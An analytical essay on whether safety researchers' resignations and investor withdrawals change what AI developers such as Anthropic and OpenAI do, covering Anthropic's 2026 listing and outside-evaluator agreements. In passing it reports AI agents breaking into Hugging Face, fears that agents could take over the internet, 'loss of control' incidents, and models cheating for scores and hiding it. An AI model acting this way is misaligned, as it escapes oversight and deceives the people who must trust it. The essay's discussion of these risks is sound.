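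Investors' right to withdraw their money made them a little like bank depositors, but they could use it only if OpenAI missed a deadline for changing its legal structure, not if it had a safety failure. A dozen former employees opposed OpenAI's original conversion plan in court because they thought it would weaken the charity's control. In this case, the investors' threat to withdraw worked against the control that these former employees wanted the charity to keep.

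No investor appears to have publicly sold a stake in a leading AI developer, or refused to fund one, because of the danger of its AI. This is weaker evidence of indifference than it seems, because investors rarely explain why they stayed out of a round, and the people most afraid of AI may never have invested. Those who did invest face the same free-riding problem as staff, since a seller gives up future profits while a less worried buyer takes over the shares. Professional investors also manage other people's money, so they may not feel entitled to give up profits on principle.

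The closest example of a withdrawal over safety came from a company, OpenAI. According to the Los Angeles Times, OpenAI confidentially filed for a stock market listing in June 2026, but Altman signalled in September that the company would not go ahead amid mounting safety risks. OpenAI then turned to private investors instead.

### Anthropic's listing as a test

Anthropic's listing on 19 November 2026 let ordinary investors buy shares in a leading AI developer that trained its own general-purpose models and did little else. The banks running the public sale used their option to buy more shares, which lifted the amount raised from about $81 billion to $93.5 billion, according to The Straits Times. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic also raised about $26 billion by selling shares privately to other companies.

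Press reports of the company's value differ because some count only existing shares and others add shares promised to staff (the fully diluted value). The Standard's report gives a value of $1.5 trillion at the offer and $1.3 trillion at the end of the first day, even though the share price had risen by 17%, because only the first figure includes the promised shares. The prices below come from *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* and, for 24 November, from *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (Faridi, 2026). The values for the offer and for 24 November use the share counts implied by the first day's figures.

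| November 2026 | Share price | Value of existing shares | Value with promised shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer, 18 November | $83.00 | about $1.1 trillion | about $1.5 trillion |
| First trade, 19 November | $111.50 | about $1.5 trillion | about $2.0 trillion |
| Close, 19 November | $97.17 | about $1.3 trillion | about $1.8 trillion |
| Close, 24 November | $81.91 | about $1.1 trillion | about $1.5 trillion |

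The buyers were not really a large group of independent judges. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that seven companies bought the private shares: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC. All seven make chips or sell computing power, so they benefit when Anthropic spends more. The article also cites an estimate that funds tracking stock market indexes would buy up to 30% of the publicly offered shares by the end of the year. These funds buy whatever an index contains, regardless of a company's safety record.

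Buyers also learned little about the staff from the prospectus. It devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, and Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* lists failure to retain key staff among the mundane ones, alongside regulatory obstacles. Jay Ritter, an expert on listings, says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly publish such long lists. Almost any company could give the same warning about staff, so it does not help an investor judge whether a particular researcher's departure matters.

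The prospectus warns that a serious incident involving any leading AI system could damage the whole industry's reputation and provoke sweeping regulation, even if Anthropic's models had not caused it. Investors might then abandon several developers at once, each reacting to the same incident rather than copying the others.

Public shareholders who dislike what they see at Anthropic can do little except sell. They have votes, but the founders' 50.1% outweighs them on ordinary matters. The Los Angeles Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) slightly overstates this when it says that the public will have no voice at all in how the company is run.

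### Selling before the others sell

The fall in Anthropic's share price after the first day of trading had some features of a run. Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* (2026) reports that only about 6% of the company was available to trade, so even modest sales by insiders could move the price. Shareholders who expect such sales have a reason to sell first. According to Financial Express, the company warned in its prospectus that even the perception that insiders may sell could hurt its share price and its ability to raise money.

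The lock-up has several release dates that could worry people. Up to 1.7 billion shares could become available just after the results for 2026, and up to 3 billion more after the next quarter's results or 180 days after the prospectus, whichever comes first. Either release could exceed the roughly 1.13 billion shares that the public offering eventually put on the market. The founders may also transfer up to 29% of their locked-up shares at about the 180-day point.

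However, these dates have been public since Anthropic filed its prospectus. If traders expect a wave of sales in May, they should already be paying less in November, so the release need not cause a crash. The chip company Cerebras may be a counterexample. A strategist quoted by Financial Express says its shares stayed around their offer price after it listed in May 2026, then fell in late September as locked-up shares came onto the market.

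Anthropic's fall may have had causes other than fear of insider selling. A wider sell-off in technology shares was under way, and The Straits Times also mentions rising interest rates and worries about the cost of data centres. Facebook fell below its offer price on its second day of trading in 2012, so a quick drop is not unusual. As with staff who leave together, the timing could reflect a shared cause or people acting on what they expect others to do.

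The Straits Times reports that Dario and Daniela Amodei each sold more than 3.37 million shares to the banks the day after trading began. Each amount is one seventh of the 23.65 million shares that the seven founders had already announced they would sell in the offering, so these sales were almost certainly part of that plan and less alarming than they looked. Later sales by employees should also reveal little, since most employees will have fixed the date and price weeks earlier.

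The falling share price took no cash from Anthropic, but it would make the next share sale dilute existing owners more. Raising $50 billion takes about 600 million new shares at $83 each, and twice as many at half that price. A listed company can nearly always sell shares at some price, but a private company whose main funders refuse to invest may be unable to replace them quickly.

### OpenAI's private round in the same month

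OpenAI raised money from a much smaller group at the same time. It first sought $30 billion or more at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, according to Bloomberg (relayed in Hindustan Times, *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*). Two investors told Reuters that the original valuation was $1.5 trillion (*OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says*, 2026). By 6 November it had received $11 billion at $1.25 trillion and hoped to reach as much as $20 billion. CNBC put the total at $15 billion the following week (relayed in Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI Reportedly Raises $15B At $1.25 Trillion Valuation*). The round was still open at the start of December, when OpenAI extended it, according to the Financial Times (relayed in Pritchard, 2026, *OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Round*).

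The next table compares OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's quarterly figures come from Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. Anthropic's revenue figure comes from Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026), and its operating result comes from Gulf News.

| | Anthropic's listing | OpenAI's private round |
|---|---|---|
| Highest valuation discussed | $2 trillion | $1.4–1.5 trillion |
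| Valuation of the deal | about $1.5 trillion | $1.25 trillion |
| Money first sought | $58–64 billion from the public | $30 billion or more |
| Money raised | $93.5 billion from the public, $26 billion privately | $15 billion by mid-November |
| Revenue, third quarter | $17.0 billion | about $10 billion |
| Adjusted operating result, third quarter | $2.5 billion profit | $10.9 billion loss |

Both sets of investors became more cautious that autumn. The Paypers reports that prospective buyers of Anthropic's shares lowered their estimates of the company's value to about $1.4–1.5 trillion after it briefed them on its finances in October. After the Nasdaq 100 index fell 6.4% on 5 November, they discussed $1.2–1.3 trillion. Demand then recovered so strongly that Anthropic sold more shares than planned, at a price above its intended range. Demand from OpenAI's investors did not recover in the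 same way. Bloomberg attributed OpenAI's smaller target to the fall in public markets, and said that investors were worried about spending on data centres and new political obstacles to building them.

This is poor evidence that private funders knew something the public didn't. They were reacting to the same news, and they care about public share prices because most of them expect to sell eventually through a public listing. The companies also differed too much for a fair comparison, since Anthropic's revenue was higher and OpenAI's losses were far larger. The evidence does count against the idea that a few informed funders are reliably steadier than a large market. Still, this was a partial refusal rather than a run, since OpenAI's funders cut the amount by a third or more but paid roughly 47% more per share than in March, ignoring new shares issued since then.

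### How a refused round could become a crisis

A company that can cut its spending quickly can survive a failed funding round by becoming smaller. Long contracts for computing power take away much of that freedom. Anthropic owes about $450 billion under cloud computing agreements over the next seven to ten years, and it cannot cancel most of them, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi. It must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft a total of $252 billion regardless of how much computing it uses.

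Counts of all Anthropic's computing commitments are higher, from about $800 billion in thezvi to nearly $900 billion in *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom*. They include up to $120.5 billion for SpaceXAI over terms that run into 2029, at about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). But customers mostly pay Anthropic by usage, which they can cut from one month to the next. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that slower growth could therefore leave it short of cash and raise the risk of default, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

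Suppose a company needs $60 billion over the next year beyond what its customers will pay. It has $30 billion in the bank and is trying to raise $50 billion. It must raise at least $30 billion of that $50 billion to survive, so *k* is 0.6, and with *c* at 10 each investor requires a benefit above 25. If it had $50 billion in the bank, it would need only a fifth of the round, and the required benefit would fall to 12.5. With $60 billion in the bank, it would survive the year even if every investor refused, so no investor would have to guess what the others would do.

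Anthropic is close to this last position. It had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to thezvi. The listing, the banks' extra shares and the private sale added nearly $118 billion before fees. That makes about $249 billion, not counting anything the company has earned or spent since June. If it spent a hypothetical $5 billion a month more than it took in, this money would last just over four years, while a reserve of $25 billion would last five months.

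Reserves delay a crisis, but the company still has to pay what its contracts require, so a long fall in revenue could use up the reserves. Investors who noticed the balance shrinking might also refuse to provide new money well before it ran out. A large reserve gives managers time to renegotiate or find new customers before then.

OpenAI's position is harder to judge because it does not publish its cash balance, though it probably still holds a good part of the $122 billion from its March round. At the third quarter's rate of loss, $15 billion would cover about four months and the $30 billion it first wanted about eight, but an operating loss is only a rough guide to the cash a company uses. In the spring, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI closes USD 122 billion funding round at USD 852 billion valuation*, it had an unused credit line of about $4.7 billion, which would cover less than six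 weeks at that rate. Investors who cannot see a company's reserves have to guess how badly it needs the other investors' money, so the other investors' choices matter more to them.

A failed funding round could also lead to further failed rounds by making the models worse. In *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* (Remmelt, 2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, a reader called Polar describes a loop in which disappointing models lead investors to stop paying, developers cut costs, and the next models disappoint again. Another reader, Vladimir Nesov, replied to the post that developers can cut spending on training and research at short notice, so a slowdown would mostly hurt the cloud companies that had built the data centres. That argument is weaker now than it was in April 2025, because Anthropic must now pay for a large amount of computing whether it uses it or not.

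The cloud companies would still have good reasons to be lenient. A supplier that forced Anthropic into default would lose a huge customer and be left with computing power it might have to sell cheaply. Google, Amazon and Microsoft also own shares in Anthropic, which would lose value. They could accept later payments or put in more money, as a bank's largest creditors sometimes do when they would lose more from its collapse. But if one of them stopped supporting Anthropic, it could withhold both new investment and easier terms, and smaller investors would probably take that as a reason to stay away.

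## Whether withdrawal changes what a developer does

A large funder can force a company to change its plans by withholding money, but a researcher who resigns usually can't, because the company can hire someone else. Her departure may still matter if it makes other people's complaints harder to ignore, though it may also leave fewer people to complain.

Albert Hirschman developed his theory of exit and voice after puzzling over why Nigeria's state railway served its customers badly even though lorries were competing for their freight. The government covered the railway's losses, so losing customers put little pressure on it to improve, and those who switched to lorries were the ones who would have complained most. An AI developer could be in a similar position if investors keep supplying money and the most worried researchers leave first.

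Hirschman also thought that complaints work best when managers believe the person complaining might leave. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, he criticised American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but did not resign. Each could tell himself that the policy would be worse without him, and the worse it became, the more important it seemed to stay. A safety researcher may be right to stay at a company she considers reckless so that she can restrain it, but the same reasoning would keep her there however reckless it became.

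Leaving also does not protect a researcher from a disaster that the company causes. Hirschman made a similar point about parents who move their child to a private school but still live among people educated in state schools. People in this position have reason to keep pressing for improvement after they leave.

### The case for leaving

In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, Remmelt Ellen (2024) argues that safety researchers do more harm than good by working at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. He doubts that methods of controlling AI can catch up while engineers keep making models more complex. Techniques for inspecting and aligning models also help companies sell them, and research on dangerous abilities can give colleagues ideas for building them. Managers under competitive pressure can move safety staff to other work. A serious-looking safety team also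 gives the company credibility, which helps it recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and attract customers.

80,000 Hours, the career-advice organisation that produces Rob Wiblin's podcast, disagreed, replying to Ellen that the best step for some of its readers can be a job at a leading AI company, even in a role outside safety. A good reply to his last argument is that a company that depends on its safety reputation to recruit has something to lose when safety staff leave in protest, which gives those staff some power over it while they are there.

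Wiblin wants staff to speak up but only sometimes to quit. He thinks such pressure has achieved remarkable results for the modest effort people have put into it, partly because many people inside the companies want to do the right thing.

Competition for staff can change a company's behaviour, according to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell this to the companies they turned down. Amodei says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this.

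This account flatters Anthropic, and nobody has checked it independently. Mowshowitz also notes that candidates may praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would lead other companies to overestimate how many people care. Even if Amodei is right, the method works best when someone takes a competing job and names a practice that the other company could copy. A researcher who leaves the industry because AI might kill everyone is asking companies to give up much more.

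### The case for staying

One of Ellen's readers argued that if a safety-minded person turns down a job at an AI company, someone less skilled and less worried will take it, and the company will still advertise its concern for safety. The reader added that colleagues' beliefs tend to converge, so a company where some staff keep warning of disaster will take the danger more seriously than one where nobody does. The reader thought this could justify even jobs that make AI more capable. Engineers may see developments that the safety team does not, and managers may find it harder to dismiss a worried engineer than someone whose job is to raise concerns.

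Ellen argues that people should not treat whether to work at these companies as an individual decision. If one person refuses a job, somebody else can take it. But if 80,000 Hours and similar organisations stopped recommending these jobs and explained why, a whole community would learn that the companies had not kept their side of the bargain. He says he would rather see less talented people take the jobs.

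Staff can also see things that no outsider could report. Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI fired in October 2026, wrote that in his last week he saw outside auditors bargaining with the company for small improvements in their access. He asked colleagues why the auditors were bargaining when Sam Altman had publicly promised access like an employee's. Nobody had a good answer, according to his account in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter. The public could not compare the promise with the terms until OpenAI announced the terms about six weeks later.

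Balesni's question does not seem to have changed the terms. An employee's inside knowledge helps only if managers listen or the employee can tell someone outside the developer, and confidentiality agreements limit what employees can tell outsiders.

### A formula for one departure

Let *W* be what a person's work and arguments inside the company add to safety in a year, *R* what a replacement would add, and *S* the effect of the public signal that her resignation sends. The company loses *W* − *R*, so the effect of leaving on safety is

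*S* − (*W* − *R*).

Suppose a researcher has built a system for monitoring AI agents that few others understand. Her work does 10 units of good, a replacement's would do 3, and her resignation would do 4. Leaving would have a net effect of 4 − (10 − 3) = −3, so she should stay. A colleague's work also does 10 units of good and his resignation would do 4, but the company could easily hire someone whose work would do 9. His leaving would have a net effect of 4 − (10 − 9) = +3.

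The signal is the hardest part to estimate, because most resignations change nothing and a few might change a great deal. If the decision each researcher wants to change is worth 100, the first needs more than a 7% chance of changing it to justify leaving, and the second needs more than 1%. Hardly anyone could tell whether the true chance is 1% or 7%. *S* can also be negative, for example if managers respond by telling the remaining staff less.

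Ellen and 80,000 Hours disagree mainly about *W*. If safety research at these companies does more harm than good, *W* is negative. Suppose it is −5 for a talented researcher and −4 for a less talented replacement, who does the same harmful work slightly less effectively. The talented researcher's departure then improves matters by 1 even if nobody notices it, so Ellen can prefer less talented recruits without contradicting himself.

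When people leave together, the company loses more work per person because it eventually runs out of good replacements. Suppose ten people each do work worth 10, and their replacements would do work worth 9, 8, 7 and so on, down to 0. The company loses 1 if only one person leaves, but 55 if all ten do. A joint exit therefore has to send a much stronger signal than a single exit to be worthwhile.

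That large loss also makes a joint threat to leave powerful, provided the company values the work. The most effective threats may come from the people whose departure would do the most damage, so they achieve most if the company gives way before they go, as OpenAI's board did in November 2023. But managers may not value the work as safety researchers do. A company that sees its safety team as an expense will not fear losing it, though it may fear that the engineers who build its products will leave in sympathy.

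The formula also leaves out what the leaver does next. Joe Benton and Josh Engels, who moved to METR, may do as much for safety there as before. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee, which governs safety practices across the company, according to Wiblin's introduction to *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026). Leaving did not end Christiano's influence, though few people who leave will get such a position.

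### Google and Project Maven

Google's withdrawal from Project Maven, a Pentagon drone programme, is the clearest case in which staff pressure changed what an AI company did. Gizmodo revealed Google's involvement in March 2018. In April, more than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking Google's chief executive to cancel the project and adopt a policy of never building warfare technology. The number of signatures later approached 4,000. Gizmodo's Kate Conger reported that about a dozen employees had resigned in protest by mid-May.

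On 1 June, Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told employees that Google would not renew the contract when it ended in 2019. Conger reported that Greene said the backlash had been terrible for the company. A week later, Google published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

Greene announced the decision and linked it to the protest, which is stronger evidence of the protest's influence than the timing alone. Her explanation doesn't show how much the resignations added. Google's parent company had about 85,000 employees and could easily manage without a dozen of them. The resignations may have mattered because they made managers wonder how many other signatories would follow.

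The concession was also fairly cheap. The contract was worth at least $9 million, while Google's annual revenue was over $100 billion, although according to reports on internal emails, such work could grow to $250 million a year. The protesters made two specific requests, and Google could meet both without waiting for any competitor.

After Google left Project Maven, other contractors, including Palantir, took on the work, so the protest changed Google's conduct more than the Pentagon's. A replacement company can undo the effect of a withdrawal just as a replacement employee can. Google's ban on weapons lasted only until February 2025, when the company removed it from its principles.

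### After the exits at OpenAI in 2024

OpenAI responded within days when the leaders of its Superalignment team resigned in May 2024. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that safety work had to match the stakes of each new model, and that it would be fine if this delayed releases, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). On 28 May, the company announced a safety and security committee and gave it 90 days to develop new processes. In the same post, it said it had begun training its next model.

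Sarah Kreps, a professor of government at Cornell University, saw the departures from OpenAI as a loss of opposition. She told Observer, in *Inside OpenAI’s 9-Person Safety Committee Led by All-Powerful Sam Altman* (2024), that people who did not share Altman's vision had gone and that those who remained were "all speaking with one voice". Altman led the new safety committee. Two other members, Jakub Pachocki and Aleksander Madry, had resigned when the board dismissed him in November 2023 and returned when he did.

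This resembles what happened to Nigeria's railway, but the committee did not remain under Altman's control. He left it in September 2024, and OpenAI made it an independent committee of the board under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist. Christiano now sits on it. The resignations may have contributed to this change, though OpenAI was also facing criticism from former directors and politicians.

Daniel Kokotajlo's resignation is more clearly connected to a policy change. His refusal to sign a non-disparagement agreement helped expose OpenAI's use of these agreements, and OpenAI then dropped the practice. That made it easier for people who left later to speak, but it did not directly change how OpenAI trained or released models.

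Other resignations have had no visible effect on how a company organises safety. Two days after Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI in February 2026, the newsletter Platformer reported that the company had dissolved its seven-person mission alignment team, which worked to keep AGI in line with OpenAI's founding mission. The team's leader said the work was finishing, according to Tech Brew (2026). Hitzig had left over advertising, so her exit gave OpenAI no particular reason to keep the team.

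### Four days in September 2026

On 12 September 2026, four days after Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for slower progress. Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second is that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and he thought that equally misaligned but more capable agents might be able to take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months.

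Amodei does not mention Coxon. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) argues that the two men agreed about the danger but differed over the remedy, because Amodei did not commit Anthropic to slowing down alone. He committed it only to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. The rest of his plan required coordination with competitors and then with other governments.

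Much of this was under way before Coxon resigned. In July, Amodei had signed the employees' letter asking for ways to slow AI development. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks, and on 31 August, Anthropic announced its own pause in riskier training. Coxon's resignation cannot have caused any of these. The Hugging Face break-in contributed to Amodei's essay and, KJZZ reports, to the resignation.

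The resignation could still have affected when the essay appeared. If Amodei had already decided to publish it in the eight weeks after METR's 26 August report on the break-in, and every day was equally likely, the chance of it appearing within four days after Coxon's post was 4/56, or about 7%. Coincidence is therefore possible but not very likely. The figure overstates the evidence for a link, though, because both men may have been responding to other news that month, and people would also have noticed a gap of ten days.

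In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto Romero suggests that others had prepared the public for Amodei's warning, since Coxon had just brought AI safety into the mainstream. Romero notes that some readers saw Amodei's essay as marketing before Anthropic's stock market listing. Both explanations are compatible with sincere concern. Anthropic's internal drafts and messages would show whether the resignation brought the essay forward, but the company has not published them.

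Altman's response has a more obvious cause, which is that he was matching a competitor's offer. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that he agreed the same day that the industry needed to slow down and said OpenAI would also give outside evaluators access like an employee's. A researcher's resignation from that competitor influenced him at most indirectly.

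### What Altman promised and what OpenAI signed

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) compares these agreements with Altman's promise. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic had already agreed terms with METR. The table compares those terms with the four OpenAI agreements, using details from Mowshowitz and from Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

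| Developer and assessor | Main task | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Examine risks, incidents and safety practices | Six METR staff with office space, company computers and access close to that of Anthropic's own risk teams; Anthropic may remove narrow categories of information but cannot veto findings |
| OpenAI and METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | METR sets priorities within this run; scope narrower than METR had proposed |
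| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Test whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the staff they may interview |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Check the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks at first; no public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Study the inside of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings made public |

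These terms let the assessors see much less than an employee can. None of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale. She told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. Apollo also can't publish what staff tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though it can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

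Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but points out that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which he considers an evaluator's main job. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. It also says assessors may ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list.

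Anthropic's terms are also restrictive in places. It withholds customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture from METR, and gives its other evaluators less access than METR. Evaluators on the lowest tier need approval to publish. According to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, Anthropic at first sought significant control over what reviewers could publish but became more open during the talks.

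OpenAI had several reasons to sign a safety agreement in November. It had agreed to independent assessments in the White House accord of September, and California sued it the week of the announcement over what the state called 80 incidents of "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The three researchers it fired had also urged it in a public letter to keep working with evaluators. OpenAI answered the next day that it was finalising the contracts, in a statement that Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints in full. The letter may have made the contracts harder to abandon, but it did not secure the access that Altman had promised.

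If Balesni's account is accurate, the terms were already falling short before OpenAI fired him, so the dismissals did not cause the shortfall. They did remove three people who would have objected to it.

### Changes without a resignation

Developers also change course in response to criticism when nobody leaves. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic privately circulated a draft federal law on AI. Wiblin objected that, under the draft, the federal government could stop dangerous training only if the commerce secretary persuaded a single court that catastrophe was imminent, and that any order would expire after 45 days. The draft would also have overridden much state AI safety legislation.

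After heavy criticism online, Anthropic said it would rewrite the part about state laws, and Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the matter better. In an essay on 30 November, he wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and that states should be free to go further "in most areas". Wiblin had urged Anthropic's staff to object internally, but outsiders cannot tell whether they did or how much it mattered.

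The same essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), announced a slowdown that did not depend on competitors. Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's security and alignment. It had also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei said no safety or security incident had prompted the training delay.

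Coxon had wanted slower development, and his former employer was now slowing down a little. But the announcement came nearly twelve weeks after he left, and many other people had demanded the same thing by then, including more than a thousand employees who did so before him. His resignation may have helped, but the timing is much weaker evidence here than it was in September.

The delay also counts against a common prediction that staff and safety commitments would lose influence once a developer listed on the stock market, because Anthropic announced it 11 days after its shares began trading. But this is one early case, at a company whose founders still control most of the ordinary vote.

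### If AI takes over the research

Some people expect safety staff to lose their bargaining power within a year or two because AI will be able to do their work. In the formula, *R* would rise towards *W*. A company that could replace a departing researcher with more computing power would have little reason to fear losing her, or even her whole team.

Recent progress makes this plausible. Freedom Bunker reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the code Anthropic adds to its systems. Christiano said in November 2026 that AI was starting to automate AI research as it already had mathematics, and that he expected much faster progress within a year or two. Safety researchers might lose influence even before AI can do their jobs. If companies have tolerated expensive safety teams partly to keep their best engineers happy, automating the engineers' work would remove that reason.

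Judgement is proving harder to automate. Two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt had six days at OpenAI's offices to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and far more material than they could read. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. According to Mother Jones, they warned in their report that the agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Greenblatt said the agents' results often missed key details or were wrong and overconfident.

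Whether this protects staff depends on how much safety research a company wants. Suppose ten researchers spend 60% of their time running experiments and 40% deciding what to test and what the results mean. If AI takes over the experiments, four people could make all the judgements the ten made before. A company that wanted no more research than before could then lose six of the ten without its research output falling. But a company that wanted two and a half times as much research would still need all ten, and each resignation would remove two and a half times as much research as before.

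Developers have good reason to want more, because they are running more agents and giving them longer tasks. They may still do the old amount more cheaply, especially when a competitor is close behind. The judgement gap may also close, since Christiano thinks AI could soon be better than the best humans at almost everything.

Trust is a separate problem. Christiano argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them, and that punishing the cheating sometimes teaches them to hide it better. A developer that let such models check one another would need someone else to check the result, however capable the models were. Regulators and customers may also refuse to accept an AI system's assurance that its own developer is being careful.

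A human researcher's warning carries some weight because she risks her career and shares by giving it, whereas no AI system gives up anything comparable by objecting. Her public resignation should therefore still carry weight even if the company no longer needs her labour, although the company would then have less reason to make concessions to keep her. A developer that employs four safety researchers instead of ten also has fewer people who can tell an evaluator what went wrong.
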